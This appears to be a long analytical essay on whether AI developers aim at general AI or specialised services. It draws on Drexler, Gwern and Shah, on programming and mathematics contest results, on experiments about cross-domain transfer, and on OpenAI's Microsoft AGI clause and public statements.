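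Making models larger also brings diminishing returns. A model's training error usually falls as a power of its size. Suppose error is proportional to size^(−0.1). Each doubling in size then cuts the error by about 7%, and halving the error takes ten doublings, or a model about 1,000 times as large.

These are good reasons for most firms not to build AGI. But a few developers can pay for a large general model and rent it to everyone else, just as most firms use computer chips they didn't make. A customer with a simple problem can still use a simple model.

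The post also gives a counterargument to its own point about diminishing returns. In software, the best product often earns far more than the second best, so going from 97% to 98% accuracy might be worth much more than going from 96% to 97%. This could happen partly because small gains in accuracy compound over long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and each has a 97% chance of going right, the whole task succeeds about 22% of the time, compared with about 36% at 98% per step.

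Developers can also write a set of tests for a system that does a few tasks, but it's unclear how they would test one that should be able to do anything. This probably matters more for safety than for sales. The hospital only needs to know whether the system writes good letters, and it can test a general model on that as easily as a specialised one, but it won't learn from those tests what else the model might do.

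The post's last argument is about opportunity cost. People have a comparative advantage in planning, and machines have one in jobs like recognising images at scale, so most firms should hire people and buy technology that complements them. This advice is sensible while people are the better planners, but it gets weaker as AI improves, because people start to slow the machines down.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

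In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern makes the best-known case that people will replace AI tools with agents. He was replying to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it. Karnofsky called this a tool, whereas an agent would calculate the route and then drive. The "want" in Gwern's title is a figure of speech for the pressure on people to replace tools with agents.

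Amdahl's law explains part of the pressure to remove people from the process. It says that speeding up one step helps less and less as the other steps come to dominate. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to prepare a decision and a person takes one hour to check it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 10 hours to 1.9, more than half of which is the person's checking. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave that hour. So as the AI gets faster, removing the person speeds up the process by a larger factor, which can be worth some loss of quality.

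Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked from the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and what to look up should reach better answers with less effort. Similarly, a clinical trial that adapts to early results can often finish with a fraction of the patients a fixed trial needs. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is useless, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions.

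The argument about speed is weaker against Drexler's services than against Karnofsky's tools, because the services include agents. Drexler thinks basic AI research could run with very little human involvement. He would keep people in charge of strategic decisions, which unfold slowly and which leaders won't want to give away. Gwern gives good reasons to let software act, but not to have one system do everything or to give it open-ended goals. Gwern's proof also leaves out price. If a general agent translates as well as a translation service but costs ten times as much, people who want translations will use the service.

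The argument about intelligence is harder for Drexler to answer. If a system works better when it chooses its own data, tools and computing time, developers have a reason to gradually loosen its bounds. Scott Alexander raised the same problem on Slate Star Codex, asking whether developers can keep thinking separate from agency indefinitely. He thought that if agents were more effective, there would eventually be pressure to build them, and he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

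*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes a related worry of Bostrom's about incentives. An AI can help people more when they hand it more tasks, so they may not be able to resist making a specialised tool more general, especially when several organisations are competing. This can happen without any customer asking for general intelligence. Once the hospital has its letters, it will want the system to book follow-up appointments, and then to order the drugs. A system that already has the patient's details has an advantage over a new service that would need them again.

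*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, says laboratories are already making their AIs more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. I think this is the strongest economic reply to Drexler, but it mainly predicts broad agents that do many bounded jobs. A customer who wants appointments booked doesn't need a system with open-ended goals of its own.

### Shah's objection and the arrival of language models

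Shah agrees with Drexler that services will come first, because assembled systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expects a single AGI agent to beat them at most tasks once somebody can build one, because systems trained "end to end" have tended to win. In end-to-end training, one network learns the whole job, from raw input to final result, without hand-designed stages. By Shah's account, this approach had already won in computer vision and language processing, and robotics seemed to be going the same way.

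The hospital letters show why it might happen. If a summariser passes a short text to a translator, any detail the summariser drops is lost, even one the translator needed to choose the right word. A network trained on the whole job can learn which details matter to the final letter.

Drexler had said in his talk that end-to-end training was compatible with his model, as one way of developing a service. But he doubted that anyone could train one system on everything. He asked what objective would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and said he didn't think it was "a coherent idea".

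OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. Predicting the next word turned out to be an objective that covers both organic chemistry and ancient Greek, because people have written about both. It doesn't obviously cover tennis, and it doesn't give a system open-ended goals, but it is much of the answer to Drexler's question.

Some tasks also have too few past examples for a narrow system to learn from. Alexander's example is planning a defence against nuclear attack, and Wei Dai's is predicting how disruptive a new technology will be. Both think such tasks might need general understanding, and Wei Dai adds that a general-purpose reasoner could then replace many of the narrower services. According to Slate Star Codex, Drexler accepts that such a system might need a fairly complete model of the world and the ability to learn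 on the fly, but says it would still be a service and needn't be an agent. But a service that can reason about almost anything is a general system rather than a specialised one, even if each of its jobs is bounded.

In 2023 Drexler revisited his report in light of language models. He thought his abstract model still fitted quite well, although the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but now a single model could provide many of them. This generality made specialisation easier, because developers could adapt the model to particular tasks with extra training or just with instructions.

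He admitted that this significantly weakened his argument that AGI agents would be harder to build, though he didn't think it was decisive. General agents might be more directly within reach than he had thought, and he still expected people to develop them. But he had yet to hear a persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be worth more than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents. He listed inertia and bragging rights among the bad reasons for building one.

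The remaining claim is that separate parts are easier to test and check, which is a good reason for a cautious developer to prefer services. Whether a developer who is trying to get ahead of competitors would also prefer them depends on how much quality or speed they would lose by keeping the parts separate.

### A 2026 proposal for societies of specialists

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) revives the case for specialised systems, this time mainly on grounds of energy and cost. It proposes "societies" of small language models, each superhuman in one domain. The five Princeton researchers behind it have filed patent applications on some of the components.

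Each specialist starts from a small collection of good texts. Software extracts a knowledge graph from them, a network of facts such as "this drug inhibits that protein". It then follows chains of these facts to generate reasoning exercises for training the model. This is a fairly concrete version of Drexler's service that creates services, although people still have to supply the texts and a small starting graph.

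Another model, the orchestrator, divides up the user's question and sends the parts to specialist models. For a patient with diabetic kidney disease, it might use models that specialise in diabetes, kidneys, hearts and drugs. The drug model runs only after another has assessed how well the kidneys work. A final stage looks for contradictions and checks the answer against clinical guidelines.

Belova and colleagues argue that running models now takes far more computing power than training them, 80–90% of the total by one estimate they cite, so the cost of each answer matters most. They propose choosing the model that maximises

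P / (E + λC),

where P is performance in the domain, E is lifetime energy use, C is economic cost and λ is a weight that reflects the constraints on deployment. Suppose a general model scores 95 and the denominator is 100, while a specialist scores 90 and its denominator is 5. The general model gets 0.95 and the specialist gets 18.

But a nearly useless model that scores 10 with a denominator of 0.1 gets 100 and beats them both. Belova and colleagues say in the text that a model should reach expert level, and the formula should include that as a minimum. Even then, a percentage improvement in performance above the minimum would count no more than an equal percentage saving in cost. A hospital might pay 20 times as much per letter to avoid a few dangerous mistakes.

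It's also hard to tell from their figures how much energy specialisation saves. A small model on a laptop can answer a short question with about 3 joules, while a long query to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 takes about 29 watt-hours on DeepSeek's own servers, but they say that these two workloads aren't comparable. The same long query takes only about 7 watt-hours on Microsoft's servers, so the choice of data centre alone makes a fourfold difference.

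They conclude that if a society of specialists can beat human experts in every domain, a single general intelligence is less clearly needed in practice. They support the premise partly with medical tests in which their own small model beat much larger ones. But the orchestrator still has to understand any question a user might ask, know which fields bear on it and work out which answers depend on others. This may be the hardest part of answering a question that crosses several fields. The proposal may therefore move most of the need for general ability into the orchestrator rather than remove it.

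### How well the services model describes current products

Several parts of Drexler's model describe current AI products well. Users mostly give them bounded tasks, even when the product is as autonomous as GPT-6 Astra. Learning and competence are also largely separate, as Drexler expected. GPT-5, for example, lacks long-term memory. Developers also use AI to produce training data for other AI, an early form of the automated research he described.

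Some products do coordinate specialised systems. Belova and colleagues give the example of ChemCrow, a language-model agent that uses separate chemistry tools to design molecules. An agent can likewise call AlphaFold, DeepMind's specialised system, to predict a protein's structure. Standard protocols now let agents from different companies connect to tools and to each other, much as Drexler expected based on the history of software engineering.

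But the specialists in a multi-agent product are often less separate than they look. Belova and colleagues cite MetaGPT and ChatDev, which simulate a software company with a programmer, a product manager and a tester. Both systems give a general language model different instructions for each role. This is better evidence for Drexler's 2023 view that generality facilitates specialisation than for a society of separately trained experts. The systems also provide weaker checks than Drexler wanted, because he relied on diverse, independent systems to criticise each other's work. A tester that is the same model as the programmer may well miss the same mistakes.

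The biggest difference is what happens when someone has a new task. In Drexler's model, the hospital's request sets off the design, training and testing of a new system. Today the hospital would probably write a page of instructions for a general model, attach a few old letters and see how well it did, without needing anyone to build a letter-writing service. Someone who wants an agent with an open-ended goal can likewise write the goal into the instructions and leave the model running. That won't make the model able to improve itself, but it doesn't require the conceptual breakthrough that Drexler expected them to need.

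## Experiments comparing general and specialised systems

Christiano expects developers to work on general ability if it is very useful, and Shah expects one end-to-end system to beat a collection of services at most tasks. Both predictions assume that a more general system will also be better at particular jobs.

A controlled test would give two systems the same computing power, train one broadly and the other on a single field, and compare them in that field. Published comparisons rarely do this. Most come from programming and mathematics contests, which have new problems every year and human scores for comparison. Hardly anyone pays for contest solutions, so a win is evidence of a system's ability but not of a commercial reason to build it.

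### Competitive programming

OpenAI compared three of its systems in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). o1 was a general reasoning model, meaning a language model that works through a problem step by step before answering. o1-ioi was o1 with extra training on programming and a hand-built strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. o3 was a later general model without the hand-built strategy.

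o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem. Other software ran them on invented inputs, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, scored the groups and picked 50 programs to submit, the limit for human contestants. OpenAI used a simpler method with o3, generating about 1,000 programs per problem and submitting the 50 that had taken the most computation to write.

| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | IOI 2024, out of 600 |
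|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi, extra practice only | 1807 | – |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

Specialising o1 raised its Codeforces rating by 541 points, including 407 from a hand-built strategy. o3 scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1 without using that strategy. It had learned part of the strategy during training. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two sets of answers.

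o3 had much more training than o1, so this isn't a comparison at equal cost. o1-ioi also competed live, whereas OpenAI ran o3 on the same problems afterwards, using a version with more recent training data (it checked that the contest problems weren't in there). And a "general" model may still have practised a great deal of programming. The comparison I'd most want to see is o3 with the hand-built strategy added, because o3's win doesn't show that such strategies had stopped being useful.

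Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to reach the gold standard at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Their method, described in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, generates many programs, then groups and ranks them. With one attempt per problem, the same model gets about 244 points, short of the 438 required for gold.

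Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, went further and specialised the model too. They tuned NVIDIA's general Nemotron 3 Ultra on programming problems and let it improve its programs over several rounds using the scores of earlier submissions. They ran it during IOI 2026, unofficially but under the contestants' time and submission limits. It scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human, though it used up to 760 high-end GPUs. The team's last adjustments for that contest probably mattered little, since its standard procedure averaged 521.7 over five later runs, the best of which beat the live score.

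A more general system did just as impressively in a different 2026 contest, the AtCoder World Tour Finals. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), OpenAI entered a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of extra software that let it use more computation on each problem. It solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the model also won the other division, which has open-ended optimisation tasks. OpenAI says it doesn't train its systems specifically for each competition.

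So by 2026 both approaches could beat the best people, but the two systems entered different contests, so nobody can rank them. The OpenAI paper also reports one result closer to paid work. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software faults, o3 beat o1 by 22.8 percentage points without a special strategy for that test. Spending the same effort on improving the contest strategy would not have improved this result.

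### The mathematics olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best AI entry was specialised. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. They took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

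A year later DeepMind used a version of its general model, Gemini, which read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, finished within the time limit and scored 35. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records the same score for an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI, although former medallists, not the IMO, graded that model's answers.

The two summers' results differ mostly in how much specialised work DeepMind had to add to a general model, so they don't show that general systems overtook specialised ones. AlphaProof was built around a language model, and DeepMind used a tuned Gemini to translate about a million practice problems for it. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that DeepMind gave the later Gemini extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection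 of good solutions to consult, and hints about IMO problems. That Gemini scored 83%, while publicly available general models scored below 40% on the same problems in *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 result was a smaller advance than it seemed, because models already on sale had most of the necessary ability and small improvements could bring it out. Later results fit this view. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote got a perfect score at IMO 2026. A system from Huawei did too. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) adds that an investor announced four more perfect scores, though AI agents had graded those. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's general model Claude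 Fable 5 solved every problem with each of two sets of agent software, one of which was Anthropic's ordinary coding agent.

The software around the model still made a large difference to weaker models. GLM 5.2, another general model, scored 20.7 points in its developer's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn's. The effect was larger for formal proofs. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) tested a workflow in which agents built on a general model solve problems, review the solutions, keep shared notes and verify the result. On Lean-Eval, a set of 304 research-level proofs, the specialised Seed-Prover completed 156, more than GPT-5.6 alone (112) but fewer than the workflow (251). The same workflow passed the 2026 gold thresholds in physics, chemistry and programming.

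#### Specialised versions of the same model

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), from another NVIDIA team. It compares the general Nemotron 3 Ultra with two versions of the same size that had extra training on proofs. One version learned by imitating worked proofs. The other learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good grades. Each model wrote, checked and revised its own proofs for 30 hard problems, worth 210 points in total.

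After one round, proofs that had passed each version's own checks earned 34 points for the general model and 70 for the imitator. After eight rounds, the scores were nearly equal, at 145 and 147. Counting the best available proof for every problem, the final scores were 162 for the general model, 165 for the imitator and 180 for the version with reinforcement learning. Specialised training helped, but for the imitator it mostly saved time, and this comparison leaves out the resources used for the extra training.

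The specialised versions were much stricter than the general model. In a set of 300 proofs, the general model accepted about 32% of the wrong ones and the imitator accepted 4.5%, though the imitator also rejected 69% of the correct ones. When acceptance had to be unanimous across both specialised versions, they accepted only 1.1% of the wrong proofs. This gives some support to Drexler's idea of separate services checking each other's work, but the general model also accepted the one badly wrong proof that they accepted, and all three versions share the same origin.

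NVIDIA's combined system scored 30 at IMO 2026 with official grading, one point above the gold threshold. The run took about 4,800 GPU-hours, which would cost over $14,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a test by a company that makes a coding agent, got the same score from the cheap general model DeepSeek V4 Flash for 12 cents. Cline's grading was unofficial, and about 70% of NVIDIA's computation came after its system had already found the proofs it submitted. But those caveats are small next to the difference in cost, which a ranking by score alone would leave out.

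### Small tuned models

Small specialised models can take much less computation to run. Ficek and colleagues also tuned Nemotron 3 Nano, which uses 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) for each piece of text it processes. Ultra, a larger model in the same series, uses 55 billion, so Nano needs roughly an eighteenth of the computation per word. The table gives percentage scores with one attempt per problem. ICPC is the main university programming contest, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of contest problems.

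| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, before tuning | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano, tuned | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra, before tuning | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra, tuned | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, general | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM 5.2, general | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

The tuned Nano beats the general Ultra at the IOI and falls slightly behind it on the other two tests. A customer who only wanted a model to write contest programs, and had to pick one of these two, would be sensible to choose the smaller one. Belova and colleagues hope for this kind of saving from their societies of specialists.

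The best general model in the table still scores well above every model NVIDIA tuned. Starting with a better general model also mattered more than specialised training. NVIDIA trained Ultra with one pass through about 480,000 worked solutions. Nano's training used three passes through 1.2 million, followed by reinforcement learning, but Ultra scored higher on all three tests.

The worked solutions came from DeepSeek V4 Flash. When Ficek and colleagues used GLM 5.2 as the teacher instead, tuned Ultra's IOI score rose from 50.7% to 59.4%, so a better general teacher produced a better specialised model. This result fits well with Drexler's 2023 view that generality makes specialisation easier. It fits poorly with the earlier claim that specialised services remove the need for general systems, because somebody had to build the general teacher. However, a developer can sell cheap specialised models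 without ever building a general one, as long as others keep releasing theirs.

### Where specialised systems still lead

Contest problems suit language models because both the question and the answer are text. Many scientific problems are different. AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from the sequence of its building blocks. Weather models such as DeepMind's GraphCast learn from decades of atmospheric records and predict temperatures, winds and pressures on a grid covering the whole planet. Training a model on more books wouldn't obviously improve either kind of prediction.

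*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) classifies AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI, and lists no general system at that level. This is a classification rather than an experiment, and it is two years old. But the specialised systems' advantage in these fields comes from their data and the form of their output, and a better chatbot wouldn't automatically have either.

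In weather forecasting, GraphCast is usually compared with physics simulations, not language models. Its success therefore shows that specialised machine learning works, but not how well a general model would do with the same weather records and the same amount of computing power.

General models are improving at the parts of science that people can put into words. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a general model from 2026, reports that it scored 61.6% on a test of organic chemistry that includes planning how to make a molecule, up from 50.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 5 scored 61.1% on finding errors in laboratory protocols, slightly below the 62.3% of Claude Sonnet 5, which had done far worse at chemistry. These scores compare Claude models with each other, so a drug company can't use them to decide whether to replace its specialised software.

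Developers may not have to choose between general and specialised systems, since a general agent can call AlphaFold as a tool. General ability is then useful for deciding which protein to look at and how to use the predicted structure, and developers still have a reason to build specialised systems.

### Whether narrow training makes a model broad

None of these comparisons tests the side-effect view, which depends on narrow training producing general ability. Since 2025, several groups have tested a version of this idea by training a language model with reinforcement learning in one field and then evaluating it in others.

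The most encouraging result is from *REASONING GYM* (2025). After training only on games, a model with 3 billion parameters improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a group of cognition tasks, even though it had stopped getting better at the games early on. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Their scores rose from 13% to 65% on MATH-500, a standard set of problems that differs from the training task but is still mathematics.

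Transfer to more distant fields is patchier:

- *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science all benefited from training in other fields. Logic, simulation and questions about tables gained little unless the model practised them directly.
- In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model got better at mathematics whichever of four fields it trained on. Its logic and puzzle scores hardly moved without training on logic and puzzles.
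- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training raised average puzzle scores from 9% to between 21% and 24%, but made coding worse.
- *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found negligible gains outside mathematics, and larger models got worse at a type of logic puzzle.

The last two papers report conflicting results on puzzles. They used different models and different puzzles, and a model that starts at 9% has many easy improvements available, so I wouldn't read much into either number alone. The more consistent finding is that almost any training improves performance in mathematics but not in unfamiliar kinds of logic.

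*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* offers a plausible explanation. These models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, code and science before the experiment, and reinforcement learning in any field helped them use what they had learned. They had been trained on much less of the other material, so reinforcement learning had less existing ability to bring out. If that's right, the breadth comes mainly from the broad training data, which developers chose.

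The training method also affects how general a specialised model becomes. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared models trained on mathematics in two ways. Those trained to imitate solutions lost some of their other skills, while those trained by reinforcement learning kept a more even set of skills but gained little outside mathematics. In the counterexample study, too, skills transferred with reinforcement learning but not with imitation. Yet imitation accounted for most of Nano's improvement at programming, adding about 25 points at the IOI compared with 2 from reinforcement learning. The cheapest way to make a good specialised model may therefore also be one of the least likely to make it general by accident.

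Small academic experiments might miss effects that occur in much larger training runs. Two months after the 2025 IMO, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reported that a version of Deep Think had reached gold-medal level in programming, and that this result built directly on the one in mathematics. This could be large-scale transfer between the two subjects, or the company could have reused its methods and trained a second time.

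All these experiments start with a model that someone had already made broad, but the side-effect view is supposed to explain how models become broad in the first place. A more direct test would train a model only on protein sequences, or only on chess games, and keep making it larger and better at that one task to see whether it ever became good at anything else.

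## What developers and researchers say they are aiming for

Experiments can show whether general systems do better work than specialised ones, but they can't show whether anyone is trying to build general systems. Many developers have described their aims in public. However, an executive who tells an interviewer that AGI is the goal may be trying to recruit staff, raise money or impress a government, and loses little if the company then works on something else.

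Statements deserve more weight when going back on them has worse consequences. If a company breaks a contract, the other party can sue. Investors can sue over misleading statements in the documents a company files to sell shares, though a description of the company's mission is usually too vague to be misleading. A company that ignores its charter may be embarrassed but is rarely forced to comply. Essays and interviews are even less binding.

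### OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

For nearly seven years, OpenAI had a contract whose financial terms depended on whether it had built AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording to 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Microsoft would have commercial rights to OpenAI's technology but lose them if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI explained at the time that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead.

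OpenAI's negotiation over what would happen when AGI arrived is good evidence that it had AGI as a goal in 2019. A company that only expected to sell better software would have had no reason to negotiate this. OpenAI was also passing up product revenue so that its researchers could keep working on AGI, although the sacrifice was probably smaller than it sounds, because the licence also brought in money and ChatGPT was still three years away.

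OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most valuable work, a definition too loose to settle a dispute between two companies. A 2023 agreement used a financial test instead, according to a report in The Information that Willison quotes. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

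OpenAI could have passed that test without building a general system, for example with ten narrow products that could each earn those investors $10 billion. A system that could do any job a person can do might have failed it, if competitors with similar systems had pushed prices down to cost. A company that optimised for whatever sells, as the side-effect view predicts, could willingly have signed the same agreement. So the 2023 contract is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's aims than the 2019 one, even though it was just as binding.

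The terms changed again in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel did so, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft one to dispute it. This is presumably why they wanted a panel. The new terms also made a declaration matter less, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 even if AGI came first.

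According to the same announcement, Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". The word "now" implies that the earlier terms restricted Microsoft from doing so. Companies don't usually restrict a partner from doing something they think nobody will try. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to computing-power thresholds well above what developers were using for the leading models of the time.

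In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. Two months later they appear to have dropped both. *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) says that under the amended agreement, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, and Brockman's remark at the Astra launch later confirmed this.

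The clause made large payments depend on an event that nobody could define or date, so OpenAI and Microsoft both had a good reason to remove it, whatever they were aiming for. Its removal therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had lost interest in AGI, but it does affect how much weight OpenAI's later statements deserve. In 2025, announcing AGI would have started a formal process with a lot of money at stake. Since April 2026, OpenAI has been able to announce AGI whenever it likes without changing what it owes Microsoft.

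### From the charter to a personal AGI for everyone

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018 and still on its website, says that OpenAI will try to build AGI directly, but will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is safety-conscious, shares OpenAI's values, and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

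A company that cared only about its products would have little reason to offer to help a rival. So the promise is evidence that OpenAI's founders cared about AGI itself, which counts against the claim that no developer has AGI as a goal. It is much weaker evidence about what the company would do today, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough and close enough to success, and would work out the details case by case.

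In April 2026, the day before the amended Microsoft agreement, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It repeats that the mission is to ensure AGI benefits everyone, and describes the company's goal as putting "truly general AI" in as many people's hands as possible. *Our principles* uses the term "AGI" twice, compared with 12 times in the charter, and has no equivalent of the charter's promise to stop competing and start assisting. Instead, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before going further.

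Although the vocabulary has changed, "truly general AI" is at least as clear a statement of direct pursuit as "AGI", because it names the property the company wants. The emphasis has shifted, however, from who builds the technology first to who gets to use it.

Altman also expects the "emergent behaviors" of AI to become increasingly difficult to predict as the technology advances. If he is right, developers won't know in advance exactly which abilities a new model will have. This only slightly supports the claim that general ability arrives by accident, because these developers were already trying to make a broadly able model.

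Altman's other statements have moved between AGI and superintelligence. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was turning towards superintelligence, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Now Knows How To Build AGI, Says Altman*. By that October he was describing a "personal AGI" to help people at work and at home. The Decoder reported that it would connect to ChatGPT, OpenAI's web browser and future devices, and that the company presented it as a tool rather than an all-knowing intelligence.

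*Built for broad benefit*, a June 2026 plan by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then made a personal AGI for everyone on Earth one of the company's three official goals. The others are to speed up the economy and to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki divide OpenAI's history into phases. It first did research towards AGI, then became a product company while continuing to make progress towards AGI. In the third phase, which they said was just starting, the main task is to make advanced AI cheap, plentiful and easy to use.

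OpenAI did eventually do what it had said in 2019 would change its focus. Someone who thinks AI companies work on whatever sells could reasonably cite this history, but the product OpenAI wants to sell is a general assistant. If customers will pay for generality, a company seeking revenue and a company seeking AGI will do many of the same things, as Christiano expected in 2018, and we can't tell from the company's statements which of the two it is. Evidence would have to come from cases where the two aims conflict, such as research that makes a model broader but that no customer will pay for soon.

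In the June plan, Altman and Pachocki write that automating everything "is not the future we want", and that AI should help people pursue their own goals. The personal AGI they describe would be general, but its goals would come from its owner. This is fairly close to what Drexler hoped for, although he expected many bounded services rather than a general system for everyone. The automated researcher is harder to reconcile with his view because its job would be to help build better AI, though they say it should remain steerable and accountable.

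### Whether OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra to be AGI

In September 2026, some reports went further than OpenAI had. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company says GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, and quoted the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. By that account, Astra would be the first system a major developer had officially declared to meet its own published standard.

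Brockman was more cautious with reporters, saying that people might look back in a few years and conclude that AGI had arrived at about this time, perhaps with this model. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but adds that he did not go as far as declaring it on OpenAI's behalf. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, also describes this as a personal belief, with users left to judge for themselves.

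OpenAI's material supports this more cautious reading. The top of its launch page for Astra calls the model the most intelligent and best aligned in the world and lists its test scores, but makes no claim about AGI. Business Standard also found no formal claim about AGI in the launch materials.

The scores wouldn't have proved such a claim anyway. Astra got 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. Those percentages alone don't show whether people would do better or worse, which is what matters under the charter. ARC Prize, the organisation behind another test on which Astra did extremely well, said that result wasn't proof of AGI either.

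Brockman's remark is still some evidence about OpenAI's aims. He is the company's president and ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", so he evidently thinks the company has been working towards AGI. The remark isn't evidence that OpenAI had met its own definition of AGI.

### Altman's case against a single superintelligence

In a late October interview, a few weeks after the launch, Altman seemed to point the other way, saying he would much rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*, Altman thinks society is robust because many people keep each other in check, and he had worried that AI would tend towards one centralised mind. He now finds teams of agents that check and compete with each other more promising, and says OpenAI will push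 in that direction.

Altman's hope that AIs will check each other resembles Drexler's, but Drexler's services are bounded systems that each do one kind of job. Altman wants a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence, each of which would presumably be an AGI by most definitions. His statement counts against the prediction that someone will build one dominant agent, but if anything it supports the prediction that developers will pursue generality.

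In the same interview, John Collison, the co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Altman whether it had been a mistake to train models on cybersecurity with reinforcement learning. The models were getting very good at it, he said, "but not just totally emergently". In Cheeky Pint's transcript, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), Altman doesn't dispute this, and he accepts that the public can fairly ask why companies are doing it. This is a small piece of evidence that a skill outsiders might take for a side effect of larger models was, at least partly, something developers had trained for.

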